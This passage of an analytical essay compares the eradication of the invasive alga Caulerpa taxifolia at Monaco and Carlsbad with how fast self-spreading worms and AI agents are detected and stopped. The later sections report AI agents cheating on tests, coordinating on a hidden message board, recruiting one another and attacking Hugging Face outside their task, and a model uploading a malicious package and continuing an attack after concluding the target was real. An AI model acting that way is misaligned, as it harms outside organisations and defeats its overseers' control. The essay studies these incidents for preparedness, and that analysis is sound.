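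By this standard, the Carlsbad eradication attempt had about a 30% chance of success, which fits the doubts of most of the 2002 review panel. The French infestation in 1990 and 1991 was in the same size class, so area alone can't explain why California succeeded and France did not.

The odds of eradication drop sharply once an infestation reaches about one hectare, then hardly change up to 1,000 ha. If the alga followed the same pattern, the delay that most reduced the chance of eradication was the one that let it grow past a hectare, which ended in 1989. The tenfold growth in the year after Cap Martin would have made eradication much more expensive but not much less likely. The percentages are imprecise, however, because they come from only a few dozen Californian infestations. Many of the weeds also had seeds that could lie in the soil for years, which the aquarium strain lacks, but weeds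 on land are much easier to find than algae under water.

New Zealand's record is less encouraging for small infestations. Howell (2012), in *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*, reviewed 111 programmes run by the country's conservation department. Only four had cleared every known site. Each of these covered less than a hectare in total, but many other programmes of that size had not succeeded. Among the 21 abandoned programmes, a major problem seems to have been working out how far the weed extended, so someone who clears a small patch may have found only part of the infestation.

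Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, tested the effect of speed directly. They collected data on 136 campaigns, about half of them successful, against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. They checked whether success depended on reaction time, the extent of the infestation, the authorities' knowledge and preparedness, or whether the site was on an island. Only the extent of the infestation had a clear effect.

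Pluess and colleagues also tested reaction time on its own, and it predicted success no better than a model with no explanatory factors. The separate test matters because, if delay does its harm by letting an infestation spread, an analysis that already accounts for extent would hide the effect of delay.

These campaigns don't show that speed is unimportant. The authorities reacted within a year in about three-quarters of them, so there were few slow responses to compare. Pluess and colleagues measured reaction time from the organism's arrival if they knew the date, and otherwise from the first record, so their figures mix delays in detection with delays in response. Most of the campaigns took place in glasshouses, fields and other artificial habitats, and none involved a seaweed.

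A month's delay also matters much more for some species than for others. The Atlantic oyster drill, a predatory snail, reached England around 1880, and nobody identified it as foreign until 1928. It hardly spread beyond the places where people kept American oysters, because its young don't drift. At its early growth rate, which it could not have sustained, the aquarium strain would have doubled more than a hundred times in those 48 years. Pluess and colleagues themselves recommend acting very early, while an infestation is still small. Their results suggest that officials should worry less about how many days have passed since discovery and more about how far the organism has spread.

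### Shelter, warning, money and luck

Apart from speed, the strongest explanation for the difference is that the Carlsbad lagoon was sheltered. The alga grew there for at least four years before anyone acted, yet limited surveys of the open coast found none. Off Monaco, it reached Cap Martin within three years of the first sighting and Toulon, 150 km away, within four or five. The lagoon had apparently contained the alga before SCCAT existed. Officials thought the second Californian infestation, at Huntington Harbour, came from another aquarium rather than from the lagoon.

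Shelter also made treatment easier in California. Biologists there told the Los Angeles Times that they were fortunate to be working in calm water, where few waves could disturb the sheets. Meinesz and Hesse describe the Monaco site, below the museum, as relatively exposed, with alga on rock, sand and mud at depths of 3 to 35 m. Plastic sheets are hard to seal against uneven rock, and divers at 35 m have only minutes before they need decompression stops. These conditions would have mattered little in 1984, when the alga covered a single square metre, but were a much greater handicap by 1990.

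Prior warning, which Monaco lacked, probably explains why recognition took three days at Carlsbad. But England's experience with another seaweed, *Sargassum muticum*, shows that eradication can fail even with a warning and a fast start. The species was already notorious in western North America when people found it around the Isle of Wight in the early 1970s. According to Locke and Hanson, a working group met in May 1973, decided on eradication and started removal the same month. Volunteers and staff had no suitable herbicide or machine, so they picked the seaweed by hand. It had already reproduced, and it grew back over the cleared areas. By September 1976 the effort had clearly failed. California had the advantages of a method that worked and an alga that apparently didn't reproduce sexually.

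Certainty about the alga's identity explains less of the difference. Meinesz was sure of the species in 1989, while the Californians started treatment before they had genetic results, which were delayed because the first sample had been badly preserved. The US federal listing of the strain as harmful mattered more. In Europe, some scientists thought the alga might usefully replace the native *C. prolifera*, which had died back in harsh winters. In Australia, a national committee concluded from genetic evidence that the alga in New South Wales was a native species extending its range, so it saw no need for federal intervention unless the alga caused serious losses.

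California also had a cooperative landowner. Locke and Hanson say that the power company owned the lagoon, gave $123,000 and hired the firm to map the infestation. The company had no reason to fear blame. At Monaco, the museum was best placed to remove the alga but was also its likely source, so asking for help would have meant admitting to a release. This may have discouraged it from speaking up, though there is no direct evidence of its motives before 1989.

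In 1984 a few dives would have been enough to remove the seaweed, so money made little difference, but by 1990 it mattered a great deal. By Anderson's estimate, the Californian campaign cost more in one year than France's 1998 plan budgeted for five years.

Monaco was luckier at first. Someone happened to see the alga there when it covered only a square metre, while divers in California came across it only after it had spread through a lagoon. California was lucky later to have trained divers on the spot and an official who knew how to get emergency money.

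Slow recognition looks decisive for the first four or five years at Monaco, because the museum's staff had far less alga to deal with than the Californians later did and needed neither a new method nor much money. From 1990 onwards, the other explanations are stronger, because a French campaign as fast as California's would have faced deeper water, more distant colonies and an untested method.

### Would removal off Monaco have worked?

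Removal in 1984 would probably have worked if divers had returned for several years to catch regrowth and the museum had dealt with its waste water.

Even if Monaco had removed the alga early, other aquaria would still have been a threat. *Ecology and Management of the Invasive Marine Macroalga Caulerpa taxifolia* describes *Caulerpa* species as the dominant plants in public and private saltwater aquaria for decades. Locke and Hanson add that commercial collectors took the alga from the sea off Monaco and sold it to aquarium owners around the Mediterranean, and that some of it escaped again. Early removal would have ended that supply, but not the trade between aquaria. The corals found with the alga at Les Lecques in 1992 suggest that somebody would have released it eventually.

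Removal would still have been worthwhile. In 1995 more than 90% of the colonised area lay within 10 km of the museum, so most of the alga then probably descended from the museum's plants. Without them, the Mediterranean would have had only a handful of small, younger colonies in the early 1990s. But the people who found those colonies would have known no more about the danger than the museum's staff did. California would also have lost its warning if Monaco had quietly removed the patch in 1984. There might have been no *Killer Algae*, no federal listing in 1999 and no reason for anyone at Carlsbad to hurry.

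By 1990 the prospects for eradication were much worse. The alga affected about 3 ha at Monaco and Cap Martin, less than twice the area that the Californians covered with sheets at their two sites. A large, well-funded team might have cleared that much in calm, shallow water. But even complete success there would have left the colony near Toulon and perhaps those found at Agay and Saint-Cyprien the next year, and nobody knew how many others there were.

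Locke and Hanson conclude that by 1991 it was already too late to control the spread. Success in 1990 was possible, but the chance was probably lower than the 30% success rate for Californian weeds, because the seaweed was at several sites on an open coast.

A campaign in 1990 might still have slowed the alga down. Locke and Hanson describe a model by Sharov and Liebhold in which the best policy shifts from eradication to slowing the spread, and finally to doing nothing, as the infested area grows or the harm per hectare falls. By that reasoning, France could have defended clearing only the outlying colonies in 1990, though it could hardly have defended leaving the alga alone when it covered one square metre.

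### What would it cost to act on every sighting?

The case for acting in 1984 relies on hindsight. At the time, the patch was one of many sightings of foreign species in new places, and most such species do little harm. Several other foreign seaweeds reached southern England with the same Japanese oysters that probably brought *Sargassum*. Locke and Hanson report that these seaweeds have stayed fairly confined and apparently don't threaten the local ecology. If England had tried to eradicate all of them, it would have spent money on several false alarms.

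There seems to be no good estimate of how often foreign seaweeds turn out to be harmful. For land plants, Hester, Odom and colleagues report that Australia has more than 28,000 introduced species, of which over 2,700, or about one in ten, are documented weeds. Many of the others presumably never left gardens, so the share is probably higher among plants already growing wild.

Suppose that one in ten foreign seaweeds found in the sea would become harmful, and that each response costs $92,000, the amount the Port of San Diego first provided for treatment and surveys in 2023. Ten responses would then cost $920,000 for each harmful species, less than a third of the contractor's $3.34 million bill at Agua Hedionda. If only half the responses worked, stopping one harmful species would cost $1.84 million. But if every response cost as much as the one at Agua Hedionda, stopping one would cost at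 least $33 million. That would be hard to justify for an alga like the aquarium strain, whose economic damage nobody in the Mediterranean had estimated.

Besides costing money, the Californian response killed eelgrass beneath the sheets and kept people off the lagoon. A policy of removing anything unfamiliar would sometimes destroy a native plant, and people kept off the water by a false alarm might cooperate less the next time.

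These costs are small for a patch of a few square metres and grow quickly with its size. A sensible rule would be to keep a specimen, remove a small patch at once and find out afterwards whether it was dangerous. Officials should have better evidence of harm before closing a lagoon or covering a hectare of seabed. Monaco could have followed this rule in 1984 with a few dives. The rule would have been little use at Carlsbad, where the alga was already spread over 42 ha when anyone first saw it.

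## How quickly have self-spreading software and AI agents been detected and stopped?

In its first years off Monaco, the alga took about four and a half months to double, which left time for debate. The fastest computer worm of the early 2000s doubled in seconds. In published accounts, AI systems have not yet spread like either. But in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, and the company running them took more than a week to find out. An agent is an AI model set up to use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

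### Four kinds of spreading

People often use "self-replicating AI" for quite different things. The oldest is the worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Its author writes the instructions once, and it needs no AI.

An AI system may also release code by writing a program and putting it where other computers can reach it. The program could be a worm or an ordinary file that spreads only when somebody downloads it.

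It is harder for a model to copy itself. A model's weights are the numbers, many billions in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. To copy itself, a model would have to obtain its weights, move them to another machine with enough computing power and start running there. Its developer might then be unable to switch off the copy.

Finally, agents may send messages that draw other running agents into an action. Nothing copies itself, so the number taking part can't exceed the number that people have launched. The company that launched them can stop them all if it knows that something is wrong.

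### Two worms

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the internet. The usual rough estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and circulated fixes within about a day.

People had much less time to respond to Slammer. It began spreading slightly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft database software. A researcher had found the flaw six months earlier, and Microsoft had already issued a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from traffic logs in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes and at least 75,000 in total. The true number is probably higher, because mistakes in the worm's code kept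 many copies from contacting the researchers' monitors. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same team's online report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003).

The spread of such a worm follows a logistic curve, which is exponential at first and flattens as the worm runs out of computers to infect. If a is the share of vulnerable computers already infected, and K is the rate at which each infected computer infects others at the start, that share grows at the rate K × a × (1 − a). While a is small, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ K, so a doubling time of 8.5 seconds means each infected computer infected another about every 12 seconds.

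Growing from one computer to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes at Slammer's early speed. This fits the logs, in which the worm's traffic peaked after about three minutes and then levelled off because it had clogged the networks it was using. The alga, at its early rate off Monaco, would have taken six years to double as many times.

Code Red spread more slowly. It infected more than 359,000 computers on 19 July 2001, doubling every 37 minutes. At that rate, it would have taken about 11 hours to reach that number from a single machine, so an administrator who reacted within an hour or two could still have protected a network.

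People responded quickly to Slammer too. Within an hour, many sites were blocking its traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. But Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every computer it could. The filters therefore relieved the congested networks but didn't limit the spread.

Slammer carried no destructive instructions, yet its traffic disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre's data-entry terminals. The traffic also led to the worm's detection. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had stopped transmitting after 10 minutes, people might have taken hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found some of the infected machines. A quieter worm could therefore have spread just as fast and taken much longer to detect.

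### Can AI models copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested AI models since November 2023, checks for the skills a model would need to copy itself. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tested models were released no later than October 2025, so these figures don't cover the models involved in the 2026 incidents.

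AISI's RepliBench benchmark measures skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power without help. AISI says several of these skills are improving, "but only in controlled, simplified environments". The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also describes the institute's results as coming from controlled tests, not real-world use. AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

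A model with a 60% success rate on such tests could have a lower or higher chance than that of escaping and spreading. Suppose that copying took four independent steps and the model succeeded at each 60% of the time. It would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6^4), but if it could make ten separate attempts, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The real odds would depend on how much harder the steps are outside a test and on whether somebody noticed the failed attempts.

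### How agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability with a test called ExploitGym. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but it had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

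The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs and the messages the agents had exchanged.

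OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that errors in the test had made impossible. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one began leaving messages on an internal server that supplied the agents with software. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

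The number of agents grew from one to 50 within hours, which is nearly six doublings, but the next five doublings, not quite completed at 1,200 agents, took days. Part of the later growth came from OpenAI launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so a doubling time calculated from these counts wouldn't show how fast the board would have grown by itself.

Some agents recruited others. One became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 runs that METR picked at random included work that could be traced to this agent. It also appointed recruiters, which pressed agents with little budget left to give up their own tasks for experiments that might help the rest.

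The attack grew out of the cheating. The agents' working notes show that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, so they searched Hugging Face for records that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose private data, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 eventually took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined, although they acknowledged in their notes that the attack was outside their task.

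Almost all the agents already on the board therefore joined. But the 1,200 agents on the board were only a few per cent of those launched, presumably because an agent that could solve its task had less reason to go looking. These counts are approximate because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it says are often unreliable.

According to OpenAI's own technical report, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

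None of this was self-replication. OpenAI's timeline lists stolen credentials, source code and data, but no agent copying its own model to another machine. The agents themselves installed a small control program on Hugging Face's servers, which makes the attack partly a case of code released by AI, but nothing suggests that the program then spread on its own.

The attack weakens AISI's reassurance about controlled environments. Agents took over other organisations' real computers, which is close to one of the skills they would need to copy themselves. But they used these computers to relay requests and run small programs, which takes far less computing power than running a large model.

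### The warnings OpenAI had

Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, during training. People at OpenAI saw signs of this several times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first known message asking others for a file |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
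| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the software server |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find the intrusion and take the server offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
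| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that someone has broken in |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The length of the delay depends on whether the events from May to July were one outbreak or two. If they were one, detection took about two weeks, and the response, up to containment on 20 July, took 55 days. If the new board of 8 July was a separate outbreak, OpenAI took 11 days to detect it and one more to contain it.

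Both views have some support. Responders did remove the first board, and the agents needed a different flaw to get out again. But agents based on the research model created the second board, and OpenAI had trained that model while the first board was in use. The model may have learned to look for such a channel. If so, rebuilding the server removed the messages but did not change the model's tendency to send them.

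The people who saw the messages didn't recognise what they meant. The responders in June knew about the board, but in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of it or its significance. They treated the damaged server as a security flaw to repair, reported the flaw to the server's maker, and let the tests resume two days after taking the server offline. Agents were back on the internet within about 47 hours of the rebuilt server coming online.

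Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI concedes only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's detection and response. OpenAI had little reason to invent missed warnings, so those in the table are probably accurate, but there may have been others.

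### How the attack ended

OpenAI contained the agents a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A large share of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why they ended. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access. These two events stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

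On 19 July, OpenAI interrupted a continuing intrusion into its own systems. Agents running a different research model had found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator rights on the software server. The monitoring system raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained full control of the computer that ran the server.

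The clean-up took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. They then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### A package released by an Anthropic model

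OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

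In one of these incidents, the clearest case of an AI system releasing code, a model called Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, a public registry where programmers get Python code. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent back the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically.

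Anthropic doesn't describe the package as copying itself, so it was not a worm. Each of the 15 systems fetched it from the registry, and removing it there stopped further downloads. It could still have reached many more machines with a name that programmers often use. Anthropic also says Claude did not copy itself out of the company's systems in any of the three incidents.

The registry stopped the package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from the later review. Anthropic began that review on 23 July and halted its hacking tests the same day. It identified all three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The account doesn't say when the package was uploaded, so it is unknown how long Anthropic took to discover it. The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, which implies that Anthropic took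 roughly three months to discover that one.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic might have kept missing these incidents for much longer if OpenAI's agents had not attacked a company that detected the intrusion and reported it. Published delays therefore probably understate the usual delay, because they exclude incidents that are still undiscovered.

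### Incidents that did not spread

The other two Anthropic incidents were break-ins with no sign of spreading. In one, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and continued even after it had written in its reasoning that the company was real. In the other, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real.

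In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI explains that it paused its highest-risk tests in response, then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. Acting against outsiders is serious, but it isn't spreading, so this incident should not be counted as a case of self-replicating AI.

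### The delays side by side

The table treats OpenAI's two message boards as separate outbreaks. As before, detection means the first sign that anyone noticed the outbreak, whether or not they understood it. Where two organisations noticed an outbreak separately, the table has an entry for each.

| Case | What spread | Reach | Start to detection | Detection to effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
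| Slammer, 2003 | The worm itself | At least 75,000 computers | Under an hour | Filters within an hour of the start, too late to limit the spread |
| OpenAI's first message board, May 2026 | Messages between agents | No published count | About 2 weeks | 40 days |
| OpenAI's second message board, July 2026 | Messages, then participation in the attack | About 1,200 agents, of which about 700 attacked | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 11 days for OpenAI | 1 day for OpenAI, after Hugging Face had already cut off access |
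| Anthropic's package, 2026 | A file that other systems downloaded | 15 systems | About an hour for PyPI, unknown for Anthropic | Automatic removal by PyPI |

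## Which lessons from the alga apply to self-spreading AI harms, and which do not?

Whether a delay is dangerous depends on how fast the harm spreads. California's seventeen-day delay was short for the alga but would be far too long for a computer worm, and a self-spreading AI system could spread at any speed between the two. California's other advantages, such as the sheltered lagoon and the existing ban, have only partial counterparts in AI.

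### Delay measured in doublings

If a harm doubles every T days and people take D days to stop it, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in that time. Off Monaco, the alga at first doubled about every 4.5 months, or 137 days. At that rate, it would have grown by 9% in the 17 days California took to respond, which is about an eighth of the doubling time.

| What spreads | Doubling time | Growth in 17 days | Delay that allows 9% growth | Delay that allows thousandfold growth |
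|---|---|---|---|---|
| The alga off Monaco, 1984 to 1989 | 4.5 months | 9% | 17 days | 45 months |
| An imaginary AI system | 1 day | 131,000 times | 3 hours | 10 days |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | Past saturation | 5 minutes | 6 hours |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | Past saturation | 1 second | 85 seconds |

Nobody has published a doubling time for AI agents spreading on their own, so that row is only an illustration. The formula no longer applies once a worm runs out of computers to infect, which took Slammer about ten minutes.

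The last column shows roughly how long a capable team can safely wait. Monaco's patch took nearly four years to double ten times and reach the size of the infestation that the Californians later eradicated. Slammer doubled ten times in less than a minute and a half.

Groups don't hold shorter meetings just because a threat spreads faster. The Californian agencies took up to six days to agree on eradication, which was quick for a group of government bodies. People have time to investigate and meet before deciding if a harm doubles in months, but if it doubles in an hour, they need to have decided beforehand what will happen when an alarm goes off. On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping their tests five and a half hours after the alert. Something that doubled every hour would have grown more than 40-fold in that time.

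Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives examples of such advance decisions. For accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to supervise, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor, which he thinks could be set up now with little political difficulty. An AI system that deliberately resisted control would adapt to a fixed response, so there he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps, with the authority to take them agreed in advance.

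D should also include the time before anyone notices the problem. The alga at Carlsbad had been growing for at least four years, or nearly 11 doublings at Monaco's rate, when divers found it. The 17 days added an eighth of a doubling. Likewise, if a developer prepares a very fast response but takes weeks to notice an outbreak, most of the delay will come before detection.

### When a population would shrink anyway

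The formula assumes that the population is already growing, which isn't always true. The alga released at Notojima in Japan died in the cold without any treatment.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) adapts a model from ecology to work out when a population of AI agents would grow. Agents could multiply by stealing access keys for a commercial model, copying their own weights to another machine, or running an open-weight model (one anybody can download) on hacked computers. They could also recruit agents that are already running, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. The population loses agents when their budgets run out or somebody shuts them down.

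In the simplest version, each agent tries once per period to add others. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ the average number of agents a success adds, and μ the fraction of agents lost each period. The population grows only if κq is greater than μ, and it then doubles every ln 2 ÷ (κq − μ) periods.

Suppose κq is 0.6 and μ is 0.5, so the population doubles about every 7 periods. If defenders raise μ to 0.55, doubling takes about 14 periods, and at 0.6 the growth stops. Defenders can therefore gain time by shutting down a few more agents in each period, even if they don't make decisions any faster.

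If agents cooperate by sharing discoveries, a larger group is more likely to succeed at adding members, so the same agents may die out as a small group and multiply as a large one. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 has a 10% chance of success and needs 20% to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the population shrinks if it starts below about 463 agents and grows if it starts above that. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would see no sign that a larger group could grow.

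The threshold in this example depends heavily on the assumptions. If the group needed a 25% chance of success instead of 20%, the threshold would rise from 463 to about 2,900. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that any current system is near the threshold. They recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled conditions, and measure how the group's hacking ability changes. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but according to Crawley and Tanaka, its published results for groups of agents on security-related tasks cover at most 16 agents.

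A single fragment of the alga can start a colony, but AI agents that depend on cooperation may need a minimum number to spread. For those agents, the number that people launch together may matter more than how long people take to respond.

### Earlier comparisons with invasive species

Writers have compared AI with invasive species since at least 2018, when the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* warned that low-level algorithms gone rogue could choke the internet. Several later works, including *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), suggest that AI systems could out-compete people as an invasive species does. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the same comparison to argue against focusing on a single AI in a leading laboratory's server room.

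*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a reason to prefer this comparison to a predator-prey one. Predators and prey occupy different niches, whereas developers design AI to do things humans already do. Werdmuller (2024), in *Generated content is an invasive species in the online ecosystem*, applies the label to machine-made text and pictures that crowd out human work. That is also competition, but the text and pictures don't copy themselves.

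*Python Hunting* (2025), by the lawyers Stone and Stone, draws a much more detailed comparison between the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released in Florida's Everglades and AI-driven robots that keep running after their owners abandon them. In both cases, the victims may have nobody to sue. There was nobody to sue at Carlsbad either, because nobody identified the aquarium owner. Stone and Stone borrow ideas from wildlife law, including licences for making or owning risky machines, a tag on each machine, kill switches and bounties for removal.

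Stone and Stone first thought the differences between animals and computers limited their analogy, then decided these differences were disappearing. Some of their evidence is speculative, such as the prospect of robots with bodies of flesh. Their choice of species also affects the lesson. They think Florida is failing to control its pythons, so their case favours prevention, while Carlsbad makes a late response look more promising.

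None of these works appears to discuss *Caulerpa taxifolia* or use an invasion to estimate how fast people must respond to AI. The comparison with Monaco and Carlsbad is therefore new and untested, and its value depends on how closely the details of those invasions match those of self-spreading AI harms.

### What corresponds to California's advantages?

The federal listing of 1999 named a particular strain and put a government department in charge of it. The nearest equivalents in AI are developers' own lists of dangerous capabilities. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that needed safeguards. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) says that threat models from METR and Google DeepMind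 also include self-replication. But these lists bind only the companies that adopt them, and a company can rewrite its own list, whereas an aquarium importer couldn't remove the alga from the federal one.

Listing an invasive species is most useful before it arrives. According to Scalera (2026), specialists flagged the red imported fire ant as a top-priority threat to Europe in 2015, but the European Union listed it only in 2022. The ant had established itself in Sicily by 2019, and nobody detected it there until 2023. Scalera blames the delay between the forecast and the law. An earlier listing might have helped, but someone would still have had to find the ants.

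Specialists identified the alga at Carlsbad in only a few days because they already knew about it. When OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in June 2026, they had no earlier case to compare it with. Responders now have one, and a description of how such boards look in computer logs could help them recognize another, as Meinesz's book helped people recognize the alga in California.

Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a newsletter essay, proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier that links it to a responsible person or marks it as having none. Services could then refuse to deal with agents known to commit crimes. This would make ordinary agents easier to trace, but it would help less with an agent running on stolen computers under a stolen identity. The essay acknowledges that nobody is close to building such a system.

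A developer has more authority over its own machines than SCCAT had over the lagoon. OpenAI could stop its tests on its own, whereas SCCAT had to consult jet-ski operators and work out who owned the water. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that once agents operate across several organisations, no party could enforce a shutdown everywhere. Each company could remove agents from its own systems while the others were still deciding. Monaco and France were similarly divided over the alga, which each treated as the other's problem.

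Reporting rules can at least ensure the right people know. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days after discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority. A 15-day deadline would suit a harm that spreads as slowly as the alga. For anything much faster, a report can warn other developers but will come too late to limit the first outbreak.

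The emergency fund at Carlsbad paid for divers and chlorine. An AI company can probably fund its own response more easily than a water board could, but other organisations may have to pay for theirs. Ricciardi et al. (2011) point out that many countries train people and prepare plans for earthquakes, which are rare, but no country prepares as thoroughly for invasive species. For AI, Gruetzemacher lists several proposed response plans from 2025, including two from the research organisation RAND and one from the AI safety group Apollo. A plan without staff or a budget would resemble the fire department with no station that Anderson described.

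Anderson's "pest alarm" drill would be easy to adapt to AI. A developer could stage the discovery of a rogue agent and see who has the authority to stop the tests, who phones the affected companies and how long it all takes. At OpenAI, a drill might have revealed that the leaders in charge of detection didn't hear about warnings that other staff had seen.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were confined somewhat as the alga was in Carlsbad's lagoon. Hyperdimensional notes that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have shut them down as a last resort. Although the agents did damage elsewhere, they couldn't keep running without those computers. A model that copied its weights to machines around the world would be more like the alga on the open coast. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes that situation as having "no single off switch".

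Proving absence may be the hardest part of the response to the alga to reproduce for AI. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, as saying that it isn't obvious how many rogue AIs exist and that he wouldn't be "terribly surprised" if there were already some. He offers no evidence of any particular case, but nobody can yet put a figure on the uncertainty the way the contractor at Carlsbad did with its plastic plants.

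A developer could borrow the contractor's method by hiding harmless test agents in its own systems and counting how many its monitors find. It could then use the result to judge how much to trust a search that finds nothing. This would work only in places the developer can search, and a developer can overlook things even there. For example, OpenAI missed one version of its research model when it shut the others down in July 2026.

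Carlsbad also suggests keeping AI containment in place until the threat is eliminated. SCCAT left its sheets down for years because removing them early might have released living alga. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that relaxing containment too soon puts everyone back where they started. When OpenAI rebuilt its software server in July 2026 and resumed testing, agents were back on the internet within about two days.

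### Where software and seaweed differ

The aquarium strain was a single clone and apparently never evolved resistance to treatment. Chlorine worked on it in 2002 as it had in 2000. AI systems, however, might change in response to attempts to remove them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that copies could differ from one another, in which case the ones that best avoid detection would survive and multiply. Removing the obvious copies would then leave a population that is harder to find. Farm weeds evolve resistance to herbicides in much the same way.

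It would also be harder to confirm that an AI system was gone. A missed patch of alga usually grew until divers could see it, so three years without a find at Agua Hedionda were strong evidence of eradication. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices. A stored copy doesn't grow or use much electricity, so three years without finding one would be much weaker evidence.

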